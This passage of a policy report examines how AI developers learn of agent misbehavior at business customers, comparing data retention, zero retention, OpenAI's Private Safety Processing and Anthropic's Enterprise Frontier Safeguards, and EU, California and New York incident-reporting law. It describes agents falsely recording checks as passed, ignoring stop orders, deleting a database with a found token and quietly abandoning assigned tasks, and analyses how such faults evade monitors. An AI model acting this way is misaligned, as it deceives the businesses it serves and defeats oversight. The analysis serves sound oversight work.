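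| Chance that a fault leads to a usable report | 2% | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 1% |
| Reports | 20 | 20 |

In the business column, someone notices a fifth of the 2,000 faults, or 400. Employees report a tenth of those, or 40, and half of those reports, or 20, include enough of the record for the developer to check them. The model fails businesses twice as often, but each fault is half as likely to produce a report, so the counts are equal.

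To recover the true rate, the developer would have to divide the reports by the number of sessions and by the chance of a report:

fault rate = reports ÷ (sessions × chance of a report).

It roughly knows the first two numbers but has to guess the third. If employees passed on only 2 percent of the faults they noticed, the same 20 reports would imply 10,000 faults, or 10 per 1,000 sessions. If they noticed 80 percent of faults, and the other chances stayed as in the table, 20 reports would imply only 500 faults, or half the consumer rate. The same 20 reports could therefore mean a business rate anywhere from half to ten times the consumer rate. Random variation matters much less. When the expected number of reports is 20, the actual number will fall between 12 and 29 about 95 percent of the time.

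Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. If the developer halved the fault rate while businesses began noticing twice the share of faults, it would still receive 20 reports and might conclude that its work had no effect. A new law that made companies keep better logs would increase reports even if the model had improved.

A business could measure how likely it is to report AI misbehavior by planting faults. The bank could put 50 false "passed" entries in a copy of its files, then count how many the auditors catch and how many of those would have reached the developer with a transcript. The essay on Anthropic's risk report similarly recommends sending automated monitors known violations from time to time to check that the alarm goes off.

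### The faults most likely to be missed

The gap also changes which faults the developer hears about. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 business faults are sudden and damaging, such as a deleted database, and the other 1,800 are quiet. Employees notice 90 percent of the sudden ones, or 180, and about 12 percent of the quiet ones, or 220, which adds up to the 400 in the table. If the chances of passing on and documenting a fault are the same for both kinds, the developer receives 9 reports of sudden faults and 11 of quiet ones. Sudden faults make up 10 percent of all faults but 45 percent of the reports. The real imbalance is probably larger, because people are much more likely to complain about a lost database than about one odd entry in a file.

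Short log retention makes slow faults the hardest to investigate. An agent might gradually approve weaker loan applications, and the losses would appear a year later. By then, even a developer on default terms would have deleted its logs. The bank may also have changed models twice, and nobody could tell which one was responsible.

Even attentive people miss plausible faults. David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that reviews code, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's system. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have taken down the production database. That failure would at least have been obvious, but if the code had instead rounded every customer's interest slightly wrong, the error could have gone unnoticed for years.

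Faults spread over many steps are hard to catch even for someone reading transcripts. To spot the false sanctions entry, a reviewer has to see both the failed query and the later word "passed". If the bank's software sent a random 5 percent of individual steps for review, a fault visible in one step would have a 5 percent chance of reaching a reviewer, but both steps of this fault would be included only 0.25 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Reviewing whole sessions would solve this, but a session takes longer to read than a single step.

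All three difficulties can occur together, even inside a company that is looking for misbehavior. The essay describes an experiment in which several of Anthropic's agents shared a notebook. One agent decided not to pursue the task as Anthropic had set it, wrote this in the notebook, and kept refining old methods instead. Others did the same. Their automated scores looked normal for three days, until someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents had written their reasons there in plain language, but a bank can't count on its agents to do that.

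A business is most likely to notice faults that are sudden and costly, but reports of them don't always reach the public or even the developer. Amazon's outage was sudden, yet it became public only two months later, through four unnamed people.

### Whether businesses catch more faults themselves

Businesses may be better than consumers at noticing faults, because they test software before using it, keep logs, employ auditors and can lose a lot of money if they miss one. If so, the example's 0.2 chance of noticing a fault is too low, and the true business rate is lower than the example suggests.

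Some evidence supports this. Amazon says it reviews operational errors whether or not they affected customers, and after the December outage it began requiring peer review for access to live systems. Most of the agent tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard. Experienced staff also seem to catch many errors. In a 2025 survey that Nolan cites, senior engineers shipped nearly 2.5 times as much AI-written code as junior ones because they were better at catching its mistakes, and almost 30 percent said that fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved.

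Automated monitoring has a more mixed record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of production incidents. Monitors presumably caught most of the rest, which is more than a consumer's laptop would catch. But a monitor can detect that a service has stopped responding much more easily than it can detect that an agent has made up a result, so the share of incidents that people have to report is probably higher for misbehavior.

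Other evidence suggests that this care is uneven. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. Crane had written explicit safety rules for his agent, and it broke them. Nolan also reports that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI coding solutions that passed a prominent test. A company that relies on automated tests may therefore be less careful than it thinks.

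The objection is probably right about many large firms, but it applies more to harm than to what the developer learns. An engineer who catches a fault before release fixes it, and has even less reason to tell the developer because nothing bad has happened. In the example, if better testing doubled the chance of noticing a fault, to 0.4, but halved the chance of reporting a noticed fault, to 0.05, the developer would still get 20 reports.

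Careful internal review doesn't always clearly record what part AI played in a fault. According to Nolan, internal Amazon documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and CNBC reported that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. To test whether careful businesses make up for the missing reports, a company would have to compare the number of model faults it logged with the number it reported to the developer. No company appears to have published that comparison.

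## Choosing between retention, zero retention and automated monitoring

If businesses report so few of the faults they notice, a developer might prefer to look for faults itself. To do that, it needs either its own copy of the conversations or software that can read them wherever they are. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about which to ask of business customers, and by the autumn each had designed a compromise. Both companies were thinking mainly about hackers and spies, so it's unclear whether either compromise would catch a misbehaving model.

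### How the dispute unfolded

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable is generally available and has extra safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, which it called a conservative approach that would let it look for patterns of misuse. The rule mattered only to organizations with zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept the conversations of consumers and most businesses.

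Some of these organizations already had ZDR contracts and, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, had to switch retention on to use the new models. The rule lost Anthropic some customers, as many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, refused to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its questions, which left the public without that independent test.

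Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, urged people in those professions to learn what the retention rule meant before processing another sensitive document. Anthropic withdrew the models on June 12 in a statement that referred to the US government. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with the rule still in force.

*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* includes endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of two customers, the data company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. But Anthropic presumably chose which endorsements to publish, and by September Stripe was welcoming the chance to keep its logs in its own cloud account.

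It's hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. thezvi mentions a relatively low adoption rate for Fable 5, but customers also complained about the price. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* treats price and retention as the two big issues. Anthropic dealt with both at once, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that typical work on the new version costs 25 percent less.

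On August 14, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its own models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* quotes a passage in which Anthropic conceded that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business unless its rivals adopted similar rules. Two of the report's four risk categories had risen since February, although neither went above "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One was misalignment in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

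OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19 and presented it as a way to keep offering ZDR. OpenAI said some recent deployments had required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content, which fits Anthropic's rule. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften the rule, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1.

Willing calls this a reversal and notes that it followed OpenAI's announcement. Competition may have sped up Anthropic's work, but it probably didn't prompt it. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, and security chiefs from large banks had spent months on it.

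By late November, the two companies' terms were much closer than in June. Under both PSP and EFS, the customer can store the conversations and the developer's software scans them. The defaults still differ. Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 a Covered Model on November 9, so customers using it get 30-day retention unless they qualify for another arrangement. OpenAI lets approved customers use ZDR unless it withdraws that option for a particular model.

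### The case for keeping the record

Some attacks, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, can't be detected from any single request. If each rewording of a forbidden request has a 0.5 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 rewordings succeeds is 78 percent (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). A filter that can compare requests would detect 300 near-copies from one account, but one that discards each request after examining it would not.

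OpenAI accepts this point too. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes several requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Monitoring can also help the customer. If a thief sends requests using a bank's access key, the bank would want to know, and Anthropic says such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

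Detecting misbehavior requires this wider view less often than detecting misuse does. The bank's software resends the earlier steps of a session with each request, so the failed sanctions query and the word "passed" appear in the same request. But a long session may not fit into one request, and software often replaces the early steps with a summary. If the summary leaves out an order to stop, a scan of the later request can't show that the agent disobeyed it. Other faults are visible only across many decisions, such as 400 generous loan approvals in a row, any one of which would look like a judgment call.

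With stored records, a developer can also search for faults nobody had thought of when the sessions took place. Suppose the bank reports its false entry on November 20. A developer with transcripts could search them for other customers' agents that recorded a check as complete after a time-out, and warn those customers. Under ZDR, the developer could only send a general warning and hope customers searched their own logs.

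Anthropic did such a search itself after a safety classifier failed to run on 133 million conversations with contractors. It also raised its published estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports.

But a 30-day limit removes much of this benefit. On November 20, 164 days after the release of Fable 5, the logs would cover less than a fifth of the time since release. The earliest of the three intrusions that Anthropic found in old evaluation records was months old when Anthropic disclosed it, so a 30-day log would probably no longer have contained it.

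Monitoring also supports a broader argument for a model's safety. As thezvi summarizes part of the Risk Report, a misaligned model would have to think about serious harm many times to succeed even once, so Anthropic would catch it at least once. Anthropic makes this argument about models working inside the company, but the arithmetic also applies to models that customers use. If monitors catch 5 percent of attempts and a model makes 40, the chance of catching at least one is 87 percent. If half of those attempts can't be monitored, the chance falls to 64 percent.

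thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because it missed the three intrusions in its own records for so long. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. One is whether it can now affirm that there were no other incidents.

Anthropic's platforms for contractors are another example. Anthropic kept conversations on these platforms, but a person outside the company alerted it to misuse in April. Anthropic then confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used its models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks.

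### The case for keeping nothing

A post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website argues that the only way to guarantee that nobody can steal, leak or subpoena a prompt is not to store it. Encryption and strict access rules make theft less likely, but a bank that has promised its clients confidentiality may not want to rely on the developer's security.

Courts can override a deletion schedule. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court in 2025 ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased themselves. A preservation order requires a party to keep possible evidence and doesn't by itself let anyone read it, but customers could no longer count on their logs being deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it never kept their data.

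ZDR can also deprive people of evidence they need. Suppose the bank opens an account for a fraudulent company and one of the company's victims sues the bank. The transcript might be the best proof that the agent invented the sanctions check. A court can't make the developer preserve a transcript it never kept, so the victim would depend on the bank's copy.

The developer also writes the rules on who may read stored data, and it can change them in ways that help or hurt customers. Anthropic's June rule changed what customers with ZDR could expect from the newest models. Anthropic has since revised its help article on the rule. The July version cited a technical white paper on the threats and the privacy controls. In the October version, Anthropic dropped that reference and added that some organizations could use Fable with ZDR after all.

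A business also cannot predict which of its conversations a reviewer might open. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared in August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its specific criteria for classifying something as unsafe or as a cyberattack. The article favors the simpler promises of the large cloud companies, which it says will probably look at data only under legal process. It also discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded its publisher, is on Amazon's board.

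A retention rule also produces no records from customers who refuse it. Anthropic lets organizations with ZDR keep using its earlier models on their existing terms. If 100 banks have ZDR and 70 stay on an older model to avoid the rule, Anthropic gains records from only the other 30, which may be the banks with the least sensitive work.

On AI misbehavior, the case for zero retention is currently stronger, because the developers use stored records mainly to look for misuse. A bank that accepts retention takes on all the risks of storage, while the developer's copy helps only if someone reports a fault within the month. Retention would be much easier to justify if Anthropic started searching the records for agents that misreport their work and told customers what it found.

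### How Private Safety Processing works

PSP lets OpenAI's software read a customer's conversations without letting its staff do so. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank's software sends a request and the model answers. OpenAI's existing safety systems check that exchange by itself.
2. The content goes into storage that the bank controls. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version that keeps the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the bank controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
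3. OpenAI's automated systems read related exchanges together and look for patterns.
4. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity. The bank receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides from this signal whether to enforce its rules against the account. Its staff can't open the conversation even then, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse.
6. The bank investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain, it can choose what to send to OpenAI.

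Under ZDR with PSP, OpenAI keeps no data itself but requires the customer to set up storage. A bank that had ZDR and saved nothing would therefore have to start saving its agent's conversations. This may be the most useful part of PSP for misbehavior reports, because a bank can't prove much without a transcript.

OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one, along with a setup guide. In its August announcement, OpenAI didn't say how long the content must stay in storage, how its software decides which exchanges are related, or what categories of alert exist. The categories matter most for reports of model misbehavior, because if they all describe something a customer did wrong, a fault in the model will either go unreported or be reported in the wrong category.

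### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what EFS had to do. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the group's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, says that before a bank uses the most capable models, it must know where the data is, who has the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look at it.

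Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store conversations in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen or leaked credentials. Alerts go directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Customers asked for this because many of them work under rules about who may see legally privileged material or reports on drug safety.

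The customer has to turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. If a bank turned on only the storage, Anthropic's reviewers might still look at flagged sessions. A company's use of EFS is therefore not enough to show who can read its conversations. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the bank's cloud provider will charge the bank for storing the data, reading it or moving it out.

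Under PSP, OpenAI receives a category and severity. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts to the customer but doesn't mention any to Anthropic, so it is unclear what Anthropic would learn.

Anthropic overstates the privacy of EFS when it describes it as complete and the same as under a ZDR policy. Under ordinary ZDR, usually no copy exists anywhere unless the customer makes one, while EFS depends on a stored copy and on software that can decrypt and read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* makes the same distinction for both companies, since a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't mean that the company's systems can't. In August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the developer.

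### Proving what the scanning software did

A bank that uses either system has to trust the developer's account of what the software does with its conversations. Confidential computing can replace some of that trust with evidence. Certain processors can run a program in an isolated area of memory, called an enclave, and encrypt its contents, so the machine's operators can't read the data even while the program is working on it.

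Remote attestation lets the bank check which program is in the enclave. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The bank compares this with the fingerprint of the version it has approved. If they match, the bank's key server releases the key to the conversations. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint, so the data stays locked. The bank could approve a scanner whose only output to OpenAI is a category and a severity, and then verify that the enclave is running that scanner.

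Neither OpenAI's August announcement nor Anthropic's September one mentions these techniques, but OpenAI is at least studying them. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that they can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali describes the field as an open area of exploration and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

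Scanner updates are a particular problem when monitoring for misbehavior. To search for a newly discovered fault, the developer has to change the scanner, which changes its fingerprint, so each customer has to approve the new version. If a bank takes two months to approve new software, sessions kept for 30 days will be deleted before the new scanner can check them.

Appeals are difficult because OpenAI and the bank each hold part of the evidence. If the scanner wrongly flags the bank's agent for attacking another company, OpenAI has the label but can't find the error unless the bank shares the session, and the bank may not know what in the session triggered the alert.

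Attestation also proves only which code ran. A scanner with the correct fingerprint could still miss every false sanctions entry.

Some designs offer even more privacy. OpenPCC, a standard introduced in the post on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, hides prompts and replies from everyone but the customer. It also hides the customer's identity and protects against leaks through clues such as the timing of requests and payments. A developer that can't tell which requests come from the same customer would find it very hard to connect the steps of an attack, or to warn the customer about a faulty model.

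### Whether either system would report misbehavior

PSP could plausibly catch OpenAI's example, an agent that ignores an order to stop. Suppose a clerk tells the bank's agent to stop changing customer records, and it changes 40 more. PSP's software can find both the order and the later changes in the bank's storage, even if they were in separate requests. The bank receives a full alert and can shut the agent down. OpenAI receives a label, perhaps "agent exceeded its authority, high severity".

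That label comes with no record to check, so it is not a misbehavior report. The bank's software may have failed to pass the order on, in which case the model did nothing wrong. But OpenAI would know which customer to ask. If it counted these labels for each model version, it could also notice, without reading any conversations, that a new model seemed to ignore orders twice as often as the last one.

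It is unclear whether anyone would do this counting. OpenAI says it can use the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary, which suggests that the signal goes to the people who police accounts. They could close the bank's account, but that would not fix the model.

Anthropic names "autonomous misbehavior", alongside misuse, as a danger of more capable models, and says that recent cyberattacks can include agents that act destructively on their own. Yet none of the signals it lists for EFS describes a model that disobeys or deceives its own user. The list isn't exhaustive, and the check for stolen credentials might catch some such cases, like that of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

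Even then, the alert would go to Anthropic's customer. In that case, the customer was presumably Cursor, which would have had to tell both PocketOS and Anthropic.

The misalignment risk that Anthropic raised to "low" in August does not cover most such faults either. thezvi points out that this part of the Risk Report concerns intentional harm and explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Anthropic can reasonably give priority to catastrophes, but its definition of misalignment in the same report includes cases where the model's output looks benign, and a scanner for dangerous content is badly suited to finding those.

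A developer that can't read flagged sessions will also struggle to tell whether its scanner works. Suppose OpenAI adds a detector for agents that claim work they have not done, and the bank has 3,100 files with three false entries. If the detector catches 90 percent of false entries and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones, it will produce about 34 alerts, about three of them real. The bank's staff could sort the alerts in a day. OpenAI would see only the 34 labels, and if it treated them all as correct, it would overestimate the fault rate more than tenfold.

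Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Under both systems, those reviewers can all work for the customer. The customer could label each alert "confirmed" or "false" and send back only the label, so the developer could correct its count without seeing any content. Neither company's announcement describes such a step.

### The bank's false entry under both systems

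Suppose the bank has ZDR with PSP, and its agent writes "passed" when the sanctions database times out. OpenAI's check of that single exchange finds no breach of the usage policies. PSP then analyzes the session together with others from the same account. The agent had permission to write in the file, nobody had told it to stop, and the surrounding sessions show a bank opening accounts. This doesn't resemble any pattern OpenAI has described, so PSP probably wouldn't raise an alert. OpenAI's separate monitor of agents on its Astra models has a somewhat better chance of raising one.

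If PSP did have a category for agents that misreport their work, the bank could learn of the false entry soon afterward instead of three months later, and could run the missing check before the applicant used the account. OpenAI would learn that a session at the bank had triggered an alert, but it would need the bank's transcript to find out what the model had done.

With Fable 5.2 under EFS, the session is in the bank's own cloud account. Anthropic's systems search it for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen credentials, and find none. If a broader scan flagged the session, the alert might well go to the bank's security team, which looks for intruders. The team could correctly record that there was no attack and close the case, leaving the false entry in the file.

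Once the auditor finds the entry, the storage matters more than the scan. In the bank's example report, the fault happened on August 3 and the audit found it on November 9. A 30-day retention window would have closed on September 2. But under both PSP and EFS, the bank can control the storage, so it could keep its own copy for longer. It should choose a retention period that suits both its audits and the developer's scanner.

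### How the four arrangements compare

The table compares the arrangements for a fault like the bank's. "Full retention" means Anthropic's 30-day rule, and the EFS row applies to customers who have turned on all three options.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What evidence survives | Who learns of it | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retention | Harmful content and misuse across many requests; misbehavior if someone searches for it | A copy at Anthropic or the cloud company for 30 days, longer if flagged | Approved reviewers, if an automated system flags the session | Whether Anthropic searches business records for misbehavior |
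| ZDR alone | Misuse within one exchange; agent misconduct on OpenAI's Astra models | Usually only what the customer saves | The developer, as a classifier result or alert; otherwise only a customer who notices | Whether customers keep good logs and report what they find |
| PSP | Misuse across related exchanges; agents that exceed their authority | The customer's stored copy | The customer in full; OpenAI by category and severity | How well it detects misbehavior, and whether those who study models see the signals |
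| EFS | Cyber and biological misuse across sessions; stolen credentials | The customer's stored copy | The customer; unclear for Anthropic | Whether it looks for misbehavior at all, and what reaches Anthropic |

For the false sanctions entry, the bank would do best with PSP or EFS, a long retention period and a simple check of its own that matches each "passed" entry against the database's query numbers. That check would catch the fault more reliably than any general scanner, and the bank would then have both the alert and the transcript. But as the developers describe them, none of the four arrangements requires the bank to tell the developer what it found.

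## Writing the duty to report into law and contracts

A law or a contract could require the bank to tell OpenAI about the false sanctions entry, but as of late November 2026 neither appears to do so. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but these laws cover much graver events than an invented entry in a file, and several put the duty on a developer that may never have seen the conversation.

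### What EU law requires of the business using a system

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed reporting duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit. The "provider" develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the "deployer" uses it. The Act treats the model inside the system separately. According to the European Commission, a model becomes an AI system only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. The Commission says an agent will typically count as an AI system. A bank that builds its own agent on OpenAI's model can therefore be both the agent's provider and its deployer, while OpenAI is the model's provider.

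The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". This duty covers the deployer's copy of the logs rather than the developer's, so ZDR doesn't weaken it. Logs kept for six months would still have existed when the bank's auditor found the false entry, 98 days after the agent wrote it.

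But Article 26 doesn't require the logs to contain the full text of each exchange. A list of times and error codes might satisfy it without showing whether the agent received the time-out message. If a vendor runs the agent on its own servers, the bank may not control the logs.

Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. But if a bank built the agent itself, the bank is also the provider, and Article 26 doesn't require it to inform the company that trained the model.

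A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads parts of this definition narrowly. A breach of fundamental rights should count only if it is significant and large in scale, as when a credit scoring system excludes people from certain neighborhoods. For critical infrastructure, losing financial records can count as irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore them, so the bank's false entry does not count.

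Article 26 also includes a duty to report that applies even if no harm has occurred. If a deployer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may present a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This could cover some near misses. But the deployer must also stop using the system, so a lender's lawyers have a strong incentive to describe a near miss as an isolated error.

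### What the provider must find out and report

According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyze data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. A vendor that sells a recruitment agent built on a model under ZDR could use its own logs for this, even though the model's developer has none.

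The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to national authorities. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so. It normally has at most 15 days, counted from when it learns of the incident itself or, "where applicable", from when the deployer does. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

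After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists changes to log files among the alterations to consider. Under this rule, the bank's engineers would have had to think about the evidence before rewriting the software that handled the time-out.

### The separate duty for the most capable models

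Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the provision most likely to apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), their developers must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

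Developers can rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarizes the Code's commitment on incidents. Signatories must watch media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers, users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents. They must report an incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send updates every four weeks until they resolve it. They must then submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

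Each report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under ZDR, a developer would struggle to describe these three items without the customer's transcript.

### When the EU duties apply

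Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in three sections of the Act, including Article 26. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement doesn't mention the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so they seem to take effect on the Act's general start date, August 2, 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so the two articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2, 2027.

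Systems on the market before the relevant date face no additional obligations unless their design changes significantly. A lender that puts a credit agent into service in November 2027 might therefore avoid the log-keeping rule for some time. The regulation's explanation doesn't settle whether replacing the underlying model, which companies that build agents often do, would count as a significant change.

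### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

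- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

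A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The deletion of PocketOS's database would fall far below these thresholds. Only the provision on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm, but it covers deception of the developer, so it wouldn't apply to the bank's agent, which deceived the bank.

SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. The bank's auditor could use this route even if the developer has no transcript, but only for an incident that meets the law's definition.

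New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments this year, it largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | If the developer has no transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26 | Deployer, to the system's provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities | Serious incident | Immediately | Works from the deployer's own records |
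| EU, Article 26 | Deployer, to the provider or distributor and the authorities | Reason to think normal use presents a risk | Without undue delay | Works, but the deployer must stop using the system |
| EU, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to national authorities | Serious incident probably caused by the system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Works if the provider or deployer kept records |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Developer of a model with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Depends on what others tell the developer |
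| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services; the public may also report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Depends on the developer discovering it; the public route still works |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to the new state office | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Depends on what the developer learns |

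### A developer can report only what it knows

The central weakness of these laws is that a developer's duty to report usually starts when it learns of an incident, and ZDR limits what it can learn. Suppose both laws had been in force and the bank's false entry had been serious enough to require a report in both states. The agent wrote the entry on August 3, the auditor found it on November 9, and the bank told OpenAI on November 20. OpenAI would have had until November 23 to report it in New York and until December 5 in California.

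New York's shorter deadline would bring the report forward by 12 days, but OpenAI would still not learn of the fault for 109 days. If the bank audited its files monthly instead of quarterly, the report could come up to about two months earlier. Legislators who want earlier reports would therefore gain more from regulating how deployers check their agents than from shortening developers' deadlines.

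The EU's duty to "keep track of" incidents means more than waiting for news, but it arguably solves only part of this problem. A developer that signs the Code must look for incidents and open channels for reporting them, whether or not it stores conversations, so a lack of transcripts doesn't excuse it from acting. However, press reports and databases mostly contain cases that someone chose to publish, and the Code doesn't require the developer's customers to use the reporting channels.

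Automated monitoring makes it harder to say when a developer knows about a fault. An alert from Private Safety Processing gives OpenAI a reason to suspect a fault but no record to check. If the reporting deadline runs from reasonable suspicion, the law would push OpenAI to ask the customer what happened, but if it runs from discovery, the law might let OpenAI wait. A developer that monitors more may therefore have more to report, while one that keeps no data and scans little has less legal exposure.

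A legislature could remove that advantage by holding developers responsible for incidents they should have discovered. Developers might then find it safest to end ZDR, which would take away the confidentiality that banks and hospitals want. Putting a duty on the deployer would be less disruptive, because the deployer already has the conversation or can choose to save it.

### Where a deployer's duty fills the gap

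The EU approach works best when a business buys a high-risk system and someone gets seriously hurt. One example in the draft guidance is an AI system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so the doctor misses an otherwise easy-to-identify condition. Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that finds such a case must tell the vendor immediately and should have its logs. The hospital has this duty even if the vendor has ZDR with the model's developer.

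The model's developer could still be left unaware. The vendor must report to the authorities, but Article 73 doesn't require it to send the developer a copy. If the same model behaves the same way in another vendor's product, that vendor may not hear about the first report either.

Near misses mostly fall outside the reporting duties. In the draft guidance, the European Commission notes that the Act does not require anyone to report a mere "incident", such as a misclassification or unexpected system behavior. Suppose an AI credit agent invents an employer's confirmation of someone's salary, and a clerk notices before the lender decides on the loan. No serious incident has occurred, so the lender has to report the event only if it concludes that the system presents a risk. Yet the developer could learn as much from this case as from one in which nobody caught the error.

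Minor deceptions are even easier to leave out. The start-up's false refund message might cost one shopper $60. The same claim repeated to thousands of shoppers could matter a lot, but nobody has to add up the cases across different shops.

Most AI systems are not high-risk. When preparing its proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements. This estimate predates today's agents and counts systems rather than how much businesses use them, so it can't show what share of agentic use the rules won't cover.

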